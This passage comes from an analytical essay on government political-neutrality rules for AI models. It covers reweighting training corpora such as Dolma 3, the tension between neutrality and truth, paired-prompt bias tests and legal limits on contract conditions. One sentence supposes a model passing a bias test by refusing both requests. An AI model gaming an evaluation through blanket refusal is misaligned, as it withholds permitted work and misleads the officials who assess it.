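times on average. In RefinedWeb, one of the corpora that Ceron and colleagues sampled, 79% of the documents taking a side on environmental protection support more of it. If a poll put public support at 60%, the developer would use each supporting document (0.60 / 0.40) × (21 / 79) = 0.40 times, or drop six in every ten.

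The developer would first have to choose whose opinion to match. American agencies might want a model to reflect American opinion, but most companies sell the same model in many countries. Public opinion also changes faster than companies retrain models. A corpus that matches a poll may not produce answers that match it. The models that Liu, Xu and colleagues trained exaggerated the partisan mix of their post-training examples, and a similar exaggeration in pretraining would keep a model's answers from matching public opinion.

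Finally, a developer could weight documents by the evidence behind them, so that well-supported claims appear more often than poorly supported ones. This approach is closest to the order's truth-seeking principle, and it's clearly the best standard for questions like whether vaccines cause autism. It helps much less with deciding how high taxes should be, because people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about what matters. It also requires someone or something to judge evidence at the scale of the web. Musk's plan to have Grok rewrite the corpus ran into that problem, and the rebuilt GPT-3 quality filter scored articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets about the same.

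### Equal counts in Dolma 3

Equal shares is the only one of these standards that a developer could apply with a simple count, so it's worth trying on real data. The Dolma 3 sample, which two language models labelled, contains 18,196 left-leaning documents and 10,260 right-leaning ones. To make the counts equal by removal alone, Ai2 would have to drop

18,196 − 10,260 = 7,936

left-leaning documents, or 44% of them. That is only about 1.5% of all the documents in the sample, so the cost in lost text would be small. Alternatively, Ai2 could keep everything and use each right-leaning document 1.77 times on average. Repetition would preserve more text, but it would give extra weight to the conservative writers the corpus already contains, many of them probably bloggers, as in Olmo 2's data.

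Errors in the labels would leave part of the gap in place. If the labels missed documents as often as one of the labelling models did on expert-rated news (49% of left-leaning articles and 27% of right-leaning ones), the sample would really contain about 35,700 left-leaning documents and 14,100 right-leaning ones. Removing 7,936 of the former would leave

(35,700 − 7,936) / 14,100 = 1.97,

or nearly two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, in a corpus that passes the test of equal counts. The true error rates may be lower because Ceron and colleagues combined two models' labels, and this calculation also ignores neutral pages that the models mislabelled as partisan. Even so, a rule that demanded equal counts would depend heavily on who did the counting.

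Equal totals also don't produce balance on particular issues. Ceron and colleagues' published figures for RefinedWeb, which has much the same stances as Dolma 3, illustrate this. Suppose every document on the progressive side of an issue counts as left-leaning and every document on the other side as right-leaning, and a developer drops a random 44% of the left-leaning ones.

| Policy | Share of documents in support before | After the cut |
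|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 79% | 68% |
| Law and order | 43% | 57% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 46% | 60% |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 26% | 38% |

After the cut, the documents on migration go from a slight majority against restriction to a clear majority for it, while support for free-market policy remains well below half. Real documents don't divide this neatly, since some conservatives oppose restrictions on migration, but a single cut still can't balance issues that start with such different splits of opinion.

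A developer could instead balance each issue separately, but many documents cover several issues. An article that attacks both free trade and immigration would need a different weight for each. The developer could look for weights that come close to balancing all eight issues, much as Ai2's solver balances benchmark tasks, but someone would have to choose the issues. A rule that covered migration and taxes but not unions or guns would leave the balance on unions and guns as it was.

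### Degrees of neutrality

The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished between a state that aims not to favour any way of life and one whose policies in fact favour none. He thought the second was impracticable, because any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier than others. The executive order's ban on intentional bias resembles the first kind of neutrality. A corpus with equal shares is an attempt at the second, and it has the same difficulty, because any way of balancing it helps someone.

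Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They propose ways to approximate it in a single answer, in a whole system and across the range of systems people use. For example, a model might present several reasonable views, or its developer might be open about the model's leanings. It could also help if people could choose among models with different views, but the similar scores in *PoliticsBench* suggest that they currently have little such choice.

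An approximation of neutrality is easier to defend when it depends on the type of question. A model can describe the main positions on whether the government should restrict immigration, and the reasons for each. If asked how many people immigrated last year, it should give the official figure and mention any serious doubts about it.

### When neutral answers would be false

The order requires both truth and neutrality, and in its own examples the two requirements agree. A picture that shows an American Founding Father as the wrong race is inaccurate whatever one thinks of DEI. The requirements conflict when the evidence favours one party's position.

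Suppose 97 pages correctly report the result of an election and three claim that the loser won. To give both claims equal weight, a developer would have to use each false page about 32 times. A model trained on this reweighted data would be more balanced between the two camps but less reliable about the election. The same problem arises with any claim by either side that the evidence contradicts.

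For example, Michigan Public called Grok's answer about political violence accurate, while Musk called it false. Grok was right to give that answer under the truth-seeking principle, but an official who agreed with Musk could have marked it as partisan.

The order's definition of DEI adds to the difficulty. It includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, which few people would defend, but also incorporating "concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study both concepts, and they disagree about how well some tests of unconscious bias predict behaviour. A truthful model would have to explain that research, including its weaknesses, and it's unclear whether describing the evidence would count as incorporating the concept. M-26-04 leaves out the order's reference to DEI when it restates the neutrality principle, and GSA dropped the term from its June draft.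 These changes reduce the problem but don't settle who decides what counts as a dogma.

### Testing the answers instead

A government can avoid most of these questions about the corpus by testing what a model writes. Vought suggests giving the model pairs of prompts on political topics. An official might ask for one essay supporting rent control and another opposing it, then check whether the model refused either request and compare the essays' length and number of caveats.

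Such tests can also catch unintended bias. GSA's final clause lets the government assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content" without having to show that anyone put it there on purpose. A skew outside the order's ban on intentional bias could therefore still cause problems for a contractor.

The contractor would probably not rebuild its corpus in response. Experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that a few thousand balanced examples in post-training might be enough. Writing a system prompt for government users would take even less work. So a government can probably get more even-handed answers without changing the pretraining data.

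But paired prompts reveal little about what a model never learned. A model could write two equally polished essays on rent control even if a filter had removed tenants' accounts from its training data. It could also pass by refusing both requests. To find factual gaps, an agency would need tests built from sources the developer might have excluded, and those would be much harder to write.

### Who decides what is ideological?

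Testing still lets officials define bias. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports evaluating models for bias but says that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". She worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with its makers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause makes this harder than earlier drafts did, but he says an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly.

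Either party could misuse the clause. A later administration could keep it and treat scepticism about climate change as unsolicited ideological content. The clause lets the government suspend a model at any time, so a vendor that depends on federal sales may change its product after a phone call from an official, long before the government cancels a contract. Publishing the test questions in advance would make such pressure easier to spot, but vendors could then train their models on them. The government could avoid this by publishing the method and a sample of the questions in advance, then releasing the full set after each round of tests.

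The usual defence of neutrality requirements is that the government, like any buyer, can set terms. An agency that needs a chatbot to answer questions about benefits has good reason to refuse one that lectures people about politics, and no company has a right to a federal contract. This argument has considerable legal support. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to bar clinics from counselling patients about abortion within a family planning programme it funded.

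The Court has also limited such conditions. In a 2013 case brought by the Alliance for Open Society International, it struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government could define what its money paid for but could not use the money to control what a group said outside the programme.

That distinction favours rules about answers over rules about data. A vendor can give federal users a separate system prompt and leave its public chatbot alone, so a neutrality requirement for those users stays within the contract. It can't easily do the same with pretraining, because one corpus usually serves all its customers. If an agency made a vendor drop or add political documents, it would also influence the answers everyone else received. xAI has argued in California that even a disclosure rule interferes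 with speech by pressuring developers' choice of data, and a federal order to change the data would give a developer a stronger claim.
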